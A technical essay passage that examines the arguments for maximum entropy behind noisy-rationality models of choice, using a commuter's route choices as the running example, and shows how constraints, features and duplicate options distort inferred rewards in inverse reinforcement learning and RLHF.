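A different argument for Shannon's entropy needs no axioms. Over ten mornings with an average trip of 16 minutes, the commuter can have divided her trips among the three routes in only three ways. Each can occur in many different orders:

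| 10 min | 20 min | 40 min | Possible orders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 trips | 6 trips | 0 trips | 210 | 19% |
| 6 trips | 3 trips | 1 trip | 840 | 77% |
| 8 trips | 0 trips | 2 trips | 45 | 4% |

The middle row has the highest entropy and the most orders (10! ÷ (6! × 3! × 1!) = 840). If all 1,095 orders are equally likely, the probabilities of the three routes on any one of these mornings are .570, .345 and .085. Over a hundred mornings with the same average, they become .586, .321 and .093, which is closer to the maximum entropy distribution of .588, .319 and .094.

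Jaynes proved a general version, the concentration theorem. The number of sequences with given frequencies grows roughly as exp(n × entropy), where n is the number of trips or throws. So when n is large, almost all the sequences with the required average have frequencies close to the maximum entropy ones. If a die averages 4.5 over a thousand throws, 95% of the possible sequences have frequencies with an entropy between 1.609 and 1.614. The straight-line distribution is below that range, at 1.595. For every sequence with the straight-line frequencies, tens of millions have the maximum entropy frequencies.

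Counting treats every sequence as equally likely. Sanov's theorem, a result in probability theory, drops that assumption. If someone draws n times independently from a source distribution P, the probability that the observed frequencies come out close to some distribution F is roughly

exp(−n × relative entropy of F from P)

Frequencies far from the source distribution P are exponentially unlikely. If we know the sample's average, the most probable frequencies are those closest to P among the ones with that average. When P is uniform, the closest distribution is the one with the highest entropy.

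If you draw very large samples from a uniform source and discard every sample without the required average, the frequencies in those that remain will almost certainly be close to the maximum entropy distribution. In his note *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that this is the real reason the principle works when it does. He sees maximum entropy as a shortcut for calculating those frequencies, with no special authority as a rule of inductive logic.

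For the calculation to apply to the commuter, she would have to choose each morning's route by rolling a fair three-sided die, and the researcher would have to keep her record only if it happened to average 16 minutes. Real commuters presumably average 16 minutes because they prefer faster routes, or because of traffic, habit or school runs. Their preferences already affect the source, so there is no reason to expect it to be uniform.

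Changing the source distribution changes the inferred reward. Suppose habit gives the commuter a source distribution of .2, .6 and .2, and we again keep only long records that average 16 minutes. The most probable frequencies are about .45, .52 and .03. The multiplier, which measures the tilt away from the source, is −0.095 per minute, compared with −0.061 for a uniform source. A researcher who reads multipliers as rewards would conclude that she dislikes delay over 50% more.

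In physics, a fixed total energy does play the part of the filter. Shalizi describes a small system that exchanges energy with a much larger environment while the total stays the same. The more energy the small system has, the less remains for the environment, and the fewer arrangements the environment can be in. Counting those arrangements gives an exponential distribution for the small system, with a multiplier that depends on the environment's temperature. The nearest equivalent for a commuter might be a fixed allowance of driving hours for the year, which she spends without caring how she divides it among the mornings. Her route on any one morning would then closely follow an exponential distribution, but the multiplier would measure how tight her allowance was, not whether she enjoys driving.

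Shalizi also points out that the physicist has only an average to work with, whereas a data analyst has every observation. Ziebart and colleagues, for instance, had a GPS trace of every trip. If we require the model to match all the frequencies we have observed, maximising entropy simply returns those frequencies. Reducing them to an average means assuming that the average contains everything relevant. That may be a good assumption about drivers, but counting sequences doesn't establish it. (Uffink devoted a second paper, in 1996, to the step from observed averages to constraints.)

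A further difficulty, raised by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, is the move from a result about the long run to a probability for the next case. If all sequences of routes are equally likely, then every record of ten mornings has three equally likely continuations. The probability of each route on the eleventh morning is therefore one third, whatever happened before, so the average over the first ten mornings does not help us predict the next route. Yet reward inference uses the model to predict new trips, as Ziebart and colleagues did with the trips they had held back. Such predictions assume that new trips will have the same average as the old ones, but the counting argument gives no reason to think so.

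### The forecaster's worst case

The third argument assumes nothing about how the behaviour came about. Grünwald (2000), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, describes a game between a forecaster and nature. The forecaster announces a probability for each outcome and receives a log loss, which is −log of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. Nature may choose any true distribution that satisfies the known constraints, and the forecaster tries to minimise the largest possible expected loss.

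In the commuter's case, the constraint is an average trip of 16 minutes. The table shows the expected loss of four forecasts for three ways she might behave. Each set of three numbers gives the probabilities of the 10-, 20- and 40-minute routes.

| Forecast | Truth .4, .6, 0 | Truth .6, .3, .1 | Truth .8, 0, .2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .333, .333, .333 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| .500, .450, .050 | 0.756 | 0.955 | 1.154 |
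| .588, .319, .094 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| .700, .150, .150 | 1.281 | 0.973 | 0.665 |

The maximum entropy forecast, in the third row, has the same expected loss in every column. The second and fourth forecasts have lower losses in some columns, but their worst-case losses are higher. The uniform forecast also has a constant loss, but a higher one, because it ignores the average.

The constant loss follows from the exponential form. If P(path) = exp(θ·f) ÷ Z, then

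−log P(path) = log Z − θ·f(path)

The loss on a trip depends only on its features, in a straight line. The expected loss is therefore

log Z − θ·(true average features)

which is the same for every distribution that meets the constraint. Now take any rival forecast. Nature could let the commuter behave exactly as the maximum entropy distribution describes, since that distribution also has the required average. The forecast with the lowest expected log loss is always the true distribution, so the rival would then lose more than the maximum entropy forecast does. Its worst case must therefore be worse.

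Grünwald also describes the game as betting. Suppose tickets on the three routes each pay three times the stake, and every morning the gambler divides all his money among them in proportion to his forecast. With the maximum entropy forecast, he multiplies his money by about 7.4 over any ten mornings that average 16 minutes, whichever routes the commuter took. A gambler who puts .5 of his money on the 10-minute route, .45 on the 20-minute route and .05 on the 40-minute route multiplies it by about 31 if the commuter takes the 10-minute route four times and the 20-minute route six times. He loses about 40% of it if she takes the 10-minute route eight times and the 40-minute route twice.

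This is the most useful of the three arguments for predicting behaviour from a few averages, because it needs neither a uniform source nor a disputed axiom. But the constraints must be correct. If the commuter's true average is 20 minutes, the forecaster who assumed 16 has an expected loss of 1.14, which is higher than if they had given the routes equal probabilities.

The result also relies on log loss. Grünwald and Philip Dawid extended it in 2004 to other ways of scoring forecasts, each of which has its own version of entropy. With a penalty based on squared errors, the safest forecast minimises the sum of squared probabilities, which again gives a straight line instead of an exponential. Log loss is a natural choice for gamblers and people who compress data, but a city planner who wants to know how many cars will use a bridge may care about other errors.

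The constraints must also permit mixtures, meaning that if two distributions satisfy them, any blend of the two must as well. Grünwald gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise, adapted here to the commuter. Suppose the researcher knows that she takes the motorway on either 10% or 95% of mornings, but not which. The maximum entropy principle selects 10%, because it is slightly less certain than 95%. If the truth is 95%, the expected loss is 2.19. A forecast of 50% has an expected loss of 0.69 either way, which is the lowest worst-case loss of any forecast. Researchers face this kind of uncertainty whenever they have two rival theories of a driver, and in those cases the game no longer gives them a reason to maximise entropy.

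Grünwald suggests that we think of the maximum entropy distribution as "wrong yet useful". The forecaster knows in advance how well he will do on average, even though he doesn't know the true distribution. He also knows the average of anything that can be computed as a weighted sum of the constrained features, plus a constant. If fuel costs 10 cents a minute, the commuter's average fuel bill is $1.60 a trip under every distribution that meets the constraint. For a quantity that isn't such a sum, the constraint leaves a range. The true share of the 20-minute route could be anything from zero to 60%, and .319 is only the forecaster's safest bet. (Some of these bets also depend on how he describes the options, a problem that Grünwald uses the game to address.)

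Ziebart proved in his thesis that causal entropy carries a similar guarantee when outcomes are partly random. The forecaster now predicts each action as the trip unfolds, and his loss at each step is V(state) − Q(state, action). When we add up the steps, the later Vs cancel as they did for trips without randomness, though here only on average. The expected total is

V(start) − θ·(average features of the whole trip)

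so it is again the same for every driver with the required averages. The forecaster has to know the true chances of the random outcomes, such as how often the bridge jams, but he needs to know nothing about why the driver chooses as she does.

For the same reason, the guarantee does not imply that the multipliers are her reward weights. The commuter who always took the fastest open route also averaged 16 minutes, so the forecaster's expected loss for her is exactly the guaranteed 0.899, even though the multiplier of −0.061 per minute is a wrong estimate of how much she minds delay. In the game, the multiplier measures how the forecaster's uncertainty changes with her average travel time. If that average rose by a minute, the lowest loss he could guarantee would rise by about 0.061. The multiplier would be the same for someone with the same average who loves long drives but rarely has time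 for them.

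## Where do the constraints come from?

The forecaster's guarantee holds only if the constraint is true. Both derivations of noisy rationality treat a constraint as known. Derivation A uses a constraint on average features, and B uses one on average shortfall. A researcher observes only trips, and needs a further step to infer a constraint on a probability distribution from them.

### Data are not constraints

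In practice, people have data, and the maximum entropy principle does not specify how to turn data into a constraint. Uffink examines this step in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* (1996). Uffink points out that the usual rule, which equates an expected value with a sample average, is only one of several, that the others lead to very different probabilities, and that an argument Jaynes gave for the usual one is unsatisfactory.

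For the commuter who took the motorway on nine mornings out of ten, the usual rule sets the probability that she takes it at .9. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary trip on each road to the record, gives 10/12, or .83. (A reader of the blog post *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* raised Laplace's rule as a counterexample when the post moved from past averages to expected values.) With β = 1, the motorway is worth 2.2 units more to her than the back road under the usual rule, and 1.6 more under Laplace's. With only two roads, the constraint already fixes the whole distribution, so this difference comes from the choice of rule and not from maximising entropy.

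The usual rule, which sets the expected value equal to the sample average, does worst with small samples. Porta Mana (2009), in *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle*, used dice problems to examine when the rule gives sensible answers. Suppose someone throws a die once and reports an average of 5. The maximum entropy distribution with that average gives a six a probability of .48 and a five only .25. This is wrong as a description of the reported throw, which must have been a five, and hard to defend as a prediction of the next one, since one five is no reason to expect a six. If the single throw is a six, the rule gives a six on the next throw a probability of 1.

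The same thing happens with a commuter whom a researcher sees only once, taking the 10-minute route. The only distribution with an average of 10 minutes puts her on that route every morning, so her weight on minutes goes to minus infinity. Sampling error was a smaller worry for Ziebart and colleagues, who fitted their weights to roughly 1,850 trips in Pittsburgh. But they also proposed to personalise route advice by observing a single driver, who may supply only a handful of trips.

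Porta Mana still found the maximum entropy answers for a new throw too extreme after twelve throws, and reasonable only for large samples, though he says these judgments are partly a matter of taste. He compared the maximum entropy answers with those of several Bayesian models, which start from a prior over possible dice and update it gradually with the throws. In many of the problems the Bayesian answer had higher entropy, which is possible because those models do not force the expected value to equal the average of the throws. The maximum entropy answer was therefore the more committed one by the principle's own measure, because of the constraint rule.

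Jaynes knew that averages and expectations differ. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (Foley and Scharfenaker, 2024) quotes a 1979 passage in which he says that an observed frequency is something to condition on and cannot serve as a constraint on a distribution. He defended imposing the average as a constraint by arguing that, for large samples, it leads to the same probabilities as conditioning on the average. That may be a fair answer about sampling error, but it leaves open which quantity the researcher should average.

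In *Entropic Inference*, Caticha (2012) defends the principle. He concedes most of this but blames how people have used the method. A researcher who imposes a constraint should know that the quantity's expected value captures something relevant to the problem. In physics, energy is the relevant quantity for a system in thermal equilibrium. The physicist usually doesn't know the expected energy, but she can leave the multiplier free and find its value with a thermometer. For someone who has only data, Caticha writes, "the entropic engine cannot even get started". If he knows ten travel times, he also knows their squares, their cubes and every other function of them, and each has an average he could impose.

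For a researcher who does know the relevant quantity, Caticha replaces the usual rule with a Bayesian estimate of the multiplier. The most probable multiplier θ satisfies

expected value = sample average + (slope of the log prior at θ) ÷ n

where n is the number of observations. Suppose the researcher's prior for the commuter's weight on minutes is a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Ten mornings with an average of 16 minutes then give an expected value of 17.7 minutes and a weight of −0.043, compared with −0.061 under the usual rule. After a thousand mornings with the same average, the expected value is 16.02 and the correction hardly matters. Jaynes had left the correction out when he argued that we may always equate the two, and he had also taken the relevance of the quantity for granted. Caticha therefore calls his conclusion "doubly wrong".

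### Minutes or log minutes?

More data will shrink the correction but won't determine which feature the researcher should use. The commuter took her three routes 6, 3 and 1 times, and Derivation A matched her average travel time in minutes. The researcher could just as well describe each route by the logarithm or the square of its travel time and apply the same rule. The last column gives the odds that she would take a new 80-minute route rather than the 10-minute one.

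| Feature matched | 10 min | 20 min | 40 min | Odds, 80 min to 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log minutes | .62 | .27 | .12 | .082 |
| Minutes | .59 | .32 | .09 | .014 |
| Minutes squared | .54 | .37 | .09 | .0004 |

The distribution in each row reproduces the observed average of its own feature and has the highest entropy of any distribution that does so. The ten mornings of data barely distinguish these distributions. The record is only 2% more probable under minutes than under log minutes, and if she kept choosing routes in the same proportions, it would take about 1,250 mornings for the evidence to favor minutes by 20 to 1. Yet the probabilities these two give the 80-minute route differ by a factor of six, and those from log minutes and squared minutes differ by a factor of nearly 200.

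These are different claims about what she minds. If the feature is minutes, ten extra minutes multiply the odds by .54, whether the trip was going to take 10 minutes or 70. If the feature is log minutes, they multiply the odds by .43 for the 10-minute trip and .85 for the 70-minute trip, so she minds the extra time much less on a long drive. A researcher who picks one of these features has made an assumption about her values, and maximising entropy afterwards does not remove it.

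In *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, Shalizi objects to reducing a full record to an average. That objection applies here because keeping only the average number of minutes excludes every model in which some other detail of the record matters, including the one based on log minutes.

He also suspects that the constraint rule looks natural because we are used to distributions with one sharp peak, where the expected value is close to a typical value. If a distribution has two peaks, its expected value can lie between them, where few outcomes fall. This can happen when researchers pool data from different people. Ziebart and colleagues pooled data from their 25 drivers to learn what they call a collective utility function. If half the drivers always took the motorway and the other half never did, the fit would imply that drivers find the two roads equally attractive, which would be false of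 every driver.

The Pittsburgh features contain many assumptions of this kind. Ziebart and colleagues sorted stretches of road by type, speed and number of lanes, and junctions by the sort of turn. Every mile in a category then adds the same penalty, whether it is the first or the tenth. They also learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every stretch of road, which helps to discourage routes made up of many short ones. These choices are sensible, but they come from knowledge of driving. Their claim that the distribution has no preferences beyond those needed to match the features is true for a given list of features, and means that two routes with the same feature values get the same probability. But how much an 80-minute route repels a driver in the model depends mostly on which features are on the list.

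### A shortfall that nobody has measured

Derivation B needs no list of features, but its constraint depends on the reward that the researcher is trying to infer. Suppose he sees the commuter take the motorway on 73% of mornings and assumes that her average shortfall ε is 0.269. If the motorway is better by 1 unit, she loses 1 unit on 27% of mornings, and the constraint holds. It also holds if the *back road* is better by 0.37 units, since she then loses 0.37 units on 73% of mornings, which corresponds to a β of −2.7. To exclude the second answer, he has to assume that she tends to choose what she prefers. Even then, the gap he infers is proportional to his guess for ε.

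Nobody has measured the commuter's shortfall, and it is hard to see how anyone could without already knowing her reward. An experimenter could make the reward known by paying people for results, and then measure their shortfall, but would still have to show that the same figure applies to a drive to work.

Perhaps we don't need to know the value of expected reward. On Caticha's view, it would be enough to know that expected reward is the relevant quantity, and β could then stay free, like an unknown temperature. But this assumes that the average loss of reward is what limits people's mistakes, which is a substantial psychological claim. The usual argument for it is Simon's idea of satisficing, but the constraint fits that idea badly.

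Jeon and colleagues set expected reward *equal* to the satisfactory threshold. The table compares their constraint with two others for the three routes. Delay is the number of minutes beyond the fastest route, and reward is −1 per minute. Each cell gives the maximum entropy probabilities of the 10-, 20- and 40-minute routes.

| What "satisfactory" means | Limit of 6 minutes | Limit of 15 minutes |
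|---|---|---|
| Average delay equals the limit | .59, .32, .09 | .29, .32, .39 |
| Average delay is at most the limit | .59, .32, .09 | .33, .33, .33 |
| No trip's delay exceeds the limit | 1, 0, 0 | .50, .50, 0 |

The first row uses the constraint from Jeon and colleagues, which requires a commuter's average lateness to equal the most she is willing to accept. With the higher limit, it predicts that an easy-going commuter will take the slowest route more often than any other, so it can't be the right way to formalize "satisfactory".

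In the second row, it means "at least good enough", which is closer to ordinary usage. Choosing at random loses her 13.3 minutes on average. If she can tolerate that much, random choice meets the constraint, and no distribution has higher entropy, so the principle selects uniform choice. This reading rules out negative values of β. But uniform choice is the same whichever route she prefers, so if she is tolerant enough, her behaviour gives no evidence about her reward under this model. She might much prefer the fast route and still be happy with the others.

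The third row describes Simon's own satisficer, who rejects any route that is too slow and, as far as the researcher knows, is equally likely to take any of the rest. This row maximises entropy as the other two do, but its distribution is not exponential. Jeon and colleagues' formula assumes that the constraint is an equality and that it applies to an average instead of each choice, although they conclude that the formula models a satisficing person without adding any other assumptions about her choices.

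### Loosening the match

The simplest repair is to stop demanding an exact match. Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge in the 2008 paper that they measure sample averages and not the driver's true ones, and they cite a result by Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire on what to do about it. *Privacy constraints in regularized convex optimization* (2009) gives the formula. For each feature j, the model's average only has to lie within a tolerance Λⱼ of the observed one:

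|model average of fⱼ − observed average of fⱼ| ≤ Λⱼ

The solution is still exponential. The researcher finds its weights by minimising

−(average log-likelihood) + Σ Λⱼ|θⱼ|

so each weight pays a penalty in proportion to its size and to the uncertainty about its feature. (Ziebart and colleagues used a fitting algorithm that has a similar effect.) They add that the number of features is not much of an obstacle, because the error bounds on the averages grow only with its logarithm.

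For the commuter, the standard error of an average over ten mornings is about 3 minutes. With that tolerance, her average may lie anywhere from 13 to 19 minutes. Entropy is highest at 19 minutes, the end of the range closest to uniform choice, so her weight on minutes shrinks in magnitude from −0.061 to −0.031.

As a forecast, the looser version is a good choice. Its loss is at most 1.03 for any true average in the range. The original forecast guaranteed a loss of 0.90 if the average was exactly 16, but would lose 1.08 if it was really 19. If the average does turn out to be 16, the looser forecast loses 0.94, only slightly more than the original. Grünwald's worst-case argument still applies, and the observer can reasonably claim to have assumed less.

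The inferred reward is harder to defend. Her weight on driving time has halved because the researcher is unsure of an average, though nothing about her has changed. With a tolerance above 7.3 minutes, the weight would be exactly zero, since uniform choice would then satisfy the constraint. A weight of zero is a reasonable starting point for predicting her route, but read as a reward it is a definite claim that she doesn't care how long she spends in the car, which is quite possibly false.

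Other methods also loosen the match. *Maximum Entropy Model Correction in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) penalises the squared mismatch, with a heavier penalty where the averages are more accurate, so that a solution exists even when no distribution fits every average. Foley and Scharfenaker build the tolerances into a Bayesian prior, and note that if the tolerances are unknown, the researcher has to supply a prior for them as well. All these methods help when an average is inaccurate, but not when the researcher has averaged the wrong quantity.

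### Adding features

One response is to match more statistics. *The Art of Probability Assignment* (2012) argues that using only the mean of ten measurements violates the principle's requirement to use all the available information, since the measurements also determine a variance. We can match the commuter's variance as well as her mean by using minutes and squared minutes as features. The fit is then perfect, at .6, .3 and .1, but only one distribution satisfies the constraints, so maximizing entropy makes no difference.

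The fitted reward is about

−0.084 × minutes + 0.00048 × minutes²

which falls until a trip lasts 87 minutes and then starts to rise. So the commuter supposedly enjoys every minute after the eighty-seventh. Minutes and log minutes together also reproduce the frequencies perfectly, without this absurdity. The two perfect fits put the odds of the 80-minute route against the 10-minute one at .059 and .025.

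Richer features reduce how much the researcher's assumptions affect the inferred reward for routes already observed. For new routes, the assumptions still matter but are harder to see. A neural network that learns its own features from raw data takes this further. The researcher no longer has to choose between minutes and log minutes, but the network's design and training still determine how the reward extends beyond the observed behaviour.

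### Testing the fit

The other response is to choose some features, fit the model and see whether it predicts well. Jaynes himself did this with records of 20,000 throws of a pair of dice. He took one of his candidate features from the way a die is made. A machinist can easily cut two dimensions to the same length but may get the third slightly wrong, which would change the odds of one pair of opposite faces. The constraint therefore came from a physical hypothesis that he could test against the throws. Shalizi gives him credit for testing his models, but thinks the tests fit poorly with Jaynes's Bayesian views and don't justify the general prescription.

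I think that is right about the prescription, but testing still matters a great deal for the models.

A model that predicts well deserves some trust whatever its origin, and having the highest entropy does not make up for bad predictions. Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on 7,403 Pittsburgh trips held back from training. On average, it gave a trip nearly three times the probability that the action-level version did. That is good evidence for the path-level rule with those features. They did not report results for the same method with a different list of features, so the test gives little help in choosing which features to use.

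To tell the two models apart, a researcher needs to see the commuter face unfamiliar choices. If she kept choosing among her usual three routes, it would take years to separate the model based on minutes from the one based on log minutes. If roadworks left her with only the 40-minute and 80-minute routes, the model based on minutes predicts that she would take the longer one on 8% of mornings, and the model based on log minutes predicts 30%. Three or four weeks of roadworks would probably be enough to show which model fits better.

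## Does the answer change with how the options are described?

Maximum entropy answers depend on the choice of features and also on what the researcher counts as a separate option. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, give the example of an object we know nothing about. If we ask only whether it is colourful, maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2. Still knowing nothing about the object, we could instead ask whether it is red, whether it is blue and whether it is green, and call it colourful if any answer is yes. The probability is then 7/8, because seven of the eight combinations of answers contain a yes.

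### Six faces or fourteen outcomes

Knowing an average doesn't remove the problem. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed this in his 1986 paper *Entropy and Uncertainty*, using a die that averages 55/14, or about 3.93, spots per throw. We can describe a throw by its face, which gives six outcomes, or divide the faces into fourteen finer outcomes. The average is the same quantity in both descriptions.

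To see how the answers can differ, suppose that faces 1 to 6 carry 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 3 coloured stripes, and that the finer record also notes which stripe lies nearest the thrower. That makes fourteen outcomes. If all of them are equally likely, the average is

(1×1 + 2×2 + 3×3 + 2×4 + 3×5 + 3×6) ÷ 14 = 55/14

So the uniform distribution over the fourteen outcomes satisfies the constraint, and no distribution over them has higher entropy. The table compares the total probability this distribution gives each face with the maximum entropy distribution over six faces.

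| Description | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six faces | .111 | .129 | .150 | .174 | .202 | .234 |
| Fourteen outcomes | .071 | .143 | .214 | .143 | .214 | .214 |

Both rows average 55/14. In the second row a four is less likely than a three, only because its face has fewer stripes.

Seidenfeld's Result 2 is the general claim that the maximum entropy distribution depends on which set of possibilities we start from, even when every constraint holds in each set we compare.

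The exponential formula shows how large the effect is. If we split an option into n outcomes with the same features, each of them gets the same probability, and together they get

P(option) = n × exp(reward) ÷ Z = exp(reward + log n) ÷ Z

Splitting an option n ways therefore has the same effect on its probability as adding log n to its reward. A researcher who infers rewards from probabilities can mistake one for the other.

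### Counting routes

The example of three equally good routes from Ziebart and colleagues shows this mistake in reward inference. The path-level model gives each route one third, whereas the action-level model gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the two that share a first turn. Now suppose we know the shares but not the rewards. With β = 1, the two models infer these advantages for the separate route:

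| Observed shares (separate route first) | Path-level | Action-level |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | −0.69 |

If the driver is the commuter from earlier, who loses 0.25 units of reward for each dollar she pays, a gap of 0.69 is equivalent to a toll of $2.77. From the same data, one researcher concludes that she would pay that much to use the separate route, and another concludes that she doesn't care which route she takes.

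Ziebart and colleagues use the example against the action-level model. That model compares a route only with the alternatives at each junction, not with routes that branched off earlier, so it gives too much probability to routes with few branches. This problem is known as label bias in research on labeling sequences of words. As a result, the best route may not be the most probable. If the two routes that share a turn are each worth 0.3 more than the separate route, the model gives them 29% each and the worse route 43%. The probabilities can also change with the direction of travel. If the three routes are equally good and all meet at the destination, a driver going home chooses among them at a single junction, and the model gives each route one third.

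The path-level model avoids these oddities, but it still counts paths, and the number of paths depends on the map. Suppose the commuter's 20-minute route crosses a river at two side-by-side bridges that take the same time to cross. As before, she also has a 10-minute and a 40-minute route, and her trips average 16 minutes. One map shows a single crossing and another shows both bridges.

| Map | 10 min | 20 min | 40 min | Weight per minute |
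|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crossing | .588 | .319 | .094 | −0.061 |
| Two bridges | .496 | .456 | .048 | −0.078 |

The second map has two 20-minute paths, so a 20-minute trip gets more probability. Keeping the average at 16 minutes then requires making the 40-minute route less likely, which takes a steeper penalty on time. The extra bridge on the map therefore makes the commuter appear to dislike delay about a quarter more.

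The action-level model would not make this mistake if the bridges come after the first turn. It scores that turn by the best route beyond it, so a second, equally good bridge doesn't change the score. But if the two versions of a route split at her front door, the model would count them as two separate options.

In their Pittsburgh study, Ziebart and colleagues also restricted which paths to count, fitting their weights within a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" instead of all paths below some length. This made the computation much faster and excluded most circular routes. The restriction is sensible, but it means the distribution had maximum entropy only among distributions over paths already judged reasonable.

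### Red buses and blue buses

Economists know the same problem from an example about commuting. A commuter is equally likely to drive or to take the red bus, and the bus company then paints half its buses blue. Noisy rationality now treats her as having three equally good options and predicts that she will drive on only a third of mornings. We would expect her to keep driving half the time and to take each colour of bus a quarter of the time.

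The prediction follows from independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the relative odds of two options don't depend on what else is available. Noisy rationality satisfies IIA because the odds between two options depend only on their rewards. The odds between the car and the red bus must therefore stay at one to one under this model, so adding the blue bus lowers the probability of each by the same amount.

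Pitis defends IIA as a requirement on artificial agents in many settings, but calls this similarity effect IIA's main failure and traces it to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960. The effect can occur even when people choose rationally. Someone who wants to read on the way to work has a reason to take a bus of either colour, and if she has to carry a ladder one morning, she has a reason to avoid both. The researcher cannot see these reasons, which are the same for both buses, but noisy rationality treats the unseen reasons for taking one bus as unrelated to those for taking the other.

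Suppose she does drive half the time and split the rest between the buses. A researcher who fits noisy rationality to her choices will infer that the car is better than either bus by ln 2. Before the repainting he would have inferred no difference.

### An experiment with similar routes

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people's choices of route show this effect. They recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Each participant chose a route across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. Some saw a control version, in which one route went round the obstacle on the left and an equally short one went round on the right. A third, worse route went through the obstacle and served as the attention check. Other participants saw a test version, which added two more routes on the right with the same length and number of turns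 as the original right-hand route.

In the control version, 47.5% of participants went left. Bobu and colleagues used that figure to predict behavior in the test version, rather than assuming that people had no preference between the sides.

| Test version | Left | Three right-hand routes together |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality predicts | .23 | .77 |
| LESS predicts | .475 | .525 |
| People chose | .41 | .59 |

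LESS ("Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections") is the paper's alternative model. The observed choices differed significantly from the prediction of noisy rationality but not from LESS's. But only 37 people took the test version, so the standard error on the .41 is about 8 percentage points. The result casts doubt on noisy rationality, but it doesn't show that the extra routes had no effect. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted.

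We can use these numbers to calculate the reward that noisy rationality would wrongly infer. In the control version the left route's advantage is ln(.475 ÷ .525), or −0.10, so people slightly prefer the right. In the test version each right-hand route has an average share of .59 ÷ 3, and the advantage of the left route is

ln(.41 ÷ .197) ≈ 0.73

A robot that learned from the test version would conclude that people have a clear preference for passing obstacles on the left.

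LESS corrects for this by dividing each route's weight by the amount of company it has:

P(route) ∝ exp(reward) ÷ total similarity of all routes to this one

Similarity is highest for two routes with identical features and falls along a bell curve as their features move apart. A program sets the width of the curve from a sample of possible routes. Three identical routes each get a third of the usual weight, so together they count as one route. If every route is equally crowded by similar routes, the correction cancels out and LESS reduces to noisy rationality.

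Bobu and colleagues then used simulations to test how the correction affects reward inference. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, using eight reward functions, and inferred the reward from each set with both models. Inference was better with the model that had produced the demonstrations, so LESS was the worse choice when the simulated people followed noisy rationality.

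The simulations also showed how crowding distorts what a robot learns. A robot using noisy rationality learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many other possible routes, because those alternatives make the demonstration improbable even under the correct reward. It learns too much from a demonstration with few similar alternatives. In one case, most of the demonstrations lay in a sparse region, and the robot almost ignored two others that suggested a different reward. It inferred the correct reward, but if those two had been the ones in the sparse region, it would have inferred the wrong reward with equal confidence.

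In a final experiment, twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a mug of coffee. One task was to keep the arm away from a laptop. The arm has too many possible movements to list, so the program compares each demonstration with a sample of alternatives, and the reward it infers can depend on the sample. For single demonstrations in the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers than noisy rationality with samples of 10, 30 or 100 movements. With 300 or 1,000, there was no significant difference. When Bobu and colleagues pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, noisy rationality was more consistent than LESS. We can't tell from either result which model was more accurate, because the participants' true rewards were unknown.

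Someone also has to choose the features that LESS uses to define similarity. If travel time is the only feature, LESS counts a 20-minute motorway trip and a 20-minute drive along the coast as one option. That is probably wrong, although it would be right for the two bridges.

### Chatbots and paraphrases

Near-duplicates arise far more easily among written answers than among roads. Pitis imagines a chatbot choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of them paraphrases of one another. Noisy rationality gives the ten paraphrases 91% of the probability and the one distinct answer 9%. If a person instead tossed a coin to choose between the two ideas and then picked any paraphrase at random, the distinct answer would be chosen 50% of the time and each paraphrase 5% of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices would score the distinct answer ln 10, or about 2.3, higher than each paraphrase.

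In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) produced an error of this kind with real text, using answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5's answers were generally shorter and GPT-4's more informative. A large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's answers, both when they saw one answer from each model and when they saw one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The reward model correctly scored GPT-4's answers higher in the first case but scored GPT-3.5's higher in the second.

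Vote splitting explains the reversal. Suppose annotators choose among three informative GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, and 70% of them prefer the informative kind but don't mind which one they get. Each GPT-4 answer then wins about 23% of the time, and the GPT-3.5 answer wins 30%. Under a model that satisfies IIA, these choices imply a preference for GPT-3.5. The same reversal happens whenever fewer than 75% of annotators prefer the GPT-4 answers.

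Developers usually show annotators only two answers at a time, and Xu and colleagues say the flaw is not pronounced in that case. With two options, there is no third to split the vote. But duplicates in the full set of answers that developers choose to compare can still affect the result. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard fitting method is not robust to near-copies, which they call approximate clones.

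The standard method ranks answers in the same order as their average win rates against all the other answers in the data. This makes it similar to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores a candidate by how many rivals each voter ranks below it. Suppose that 70% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 30% rank them B, C, A. Developers then add a copy of C, which annotators choose over the original half the time.

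| Answer | Average win rate with one C | With two copies of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | .70 | .70 |
| B | .65 | .77 |
| C | .15 | .27 |

B overtakes A, although 70% of annotators still prefer A. B always beats C, whereas A beats each copy of C only 70% of the time, so adding a copy helps B more than A. The reversal depends on the annotators disagreeing. If they all shared one reward and followed the formula, the method would recover that reward with enough data, however many copies there were.

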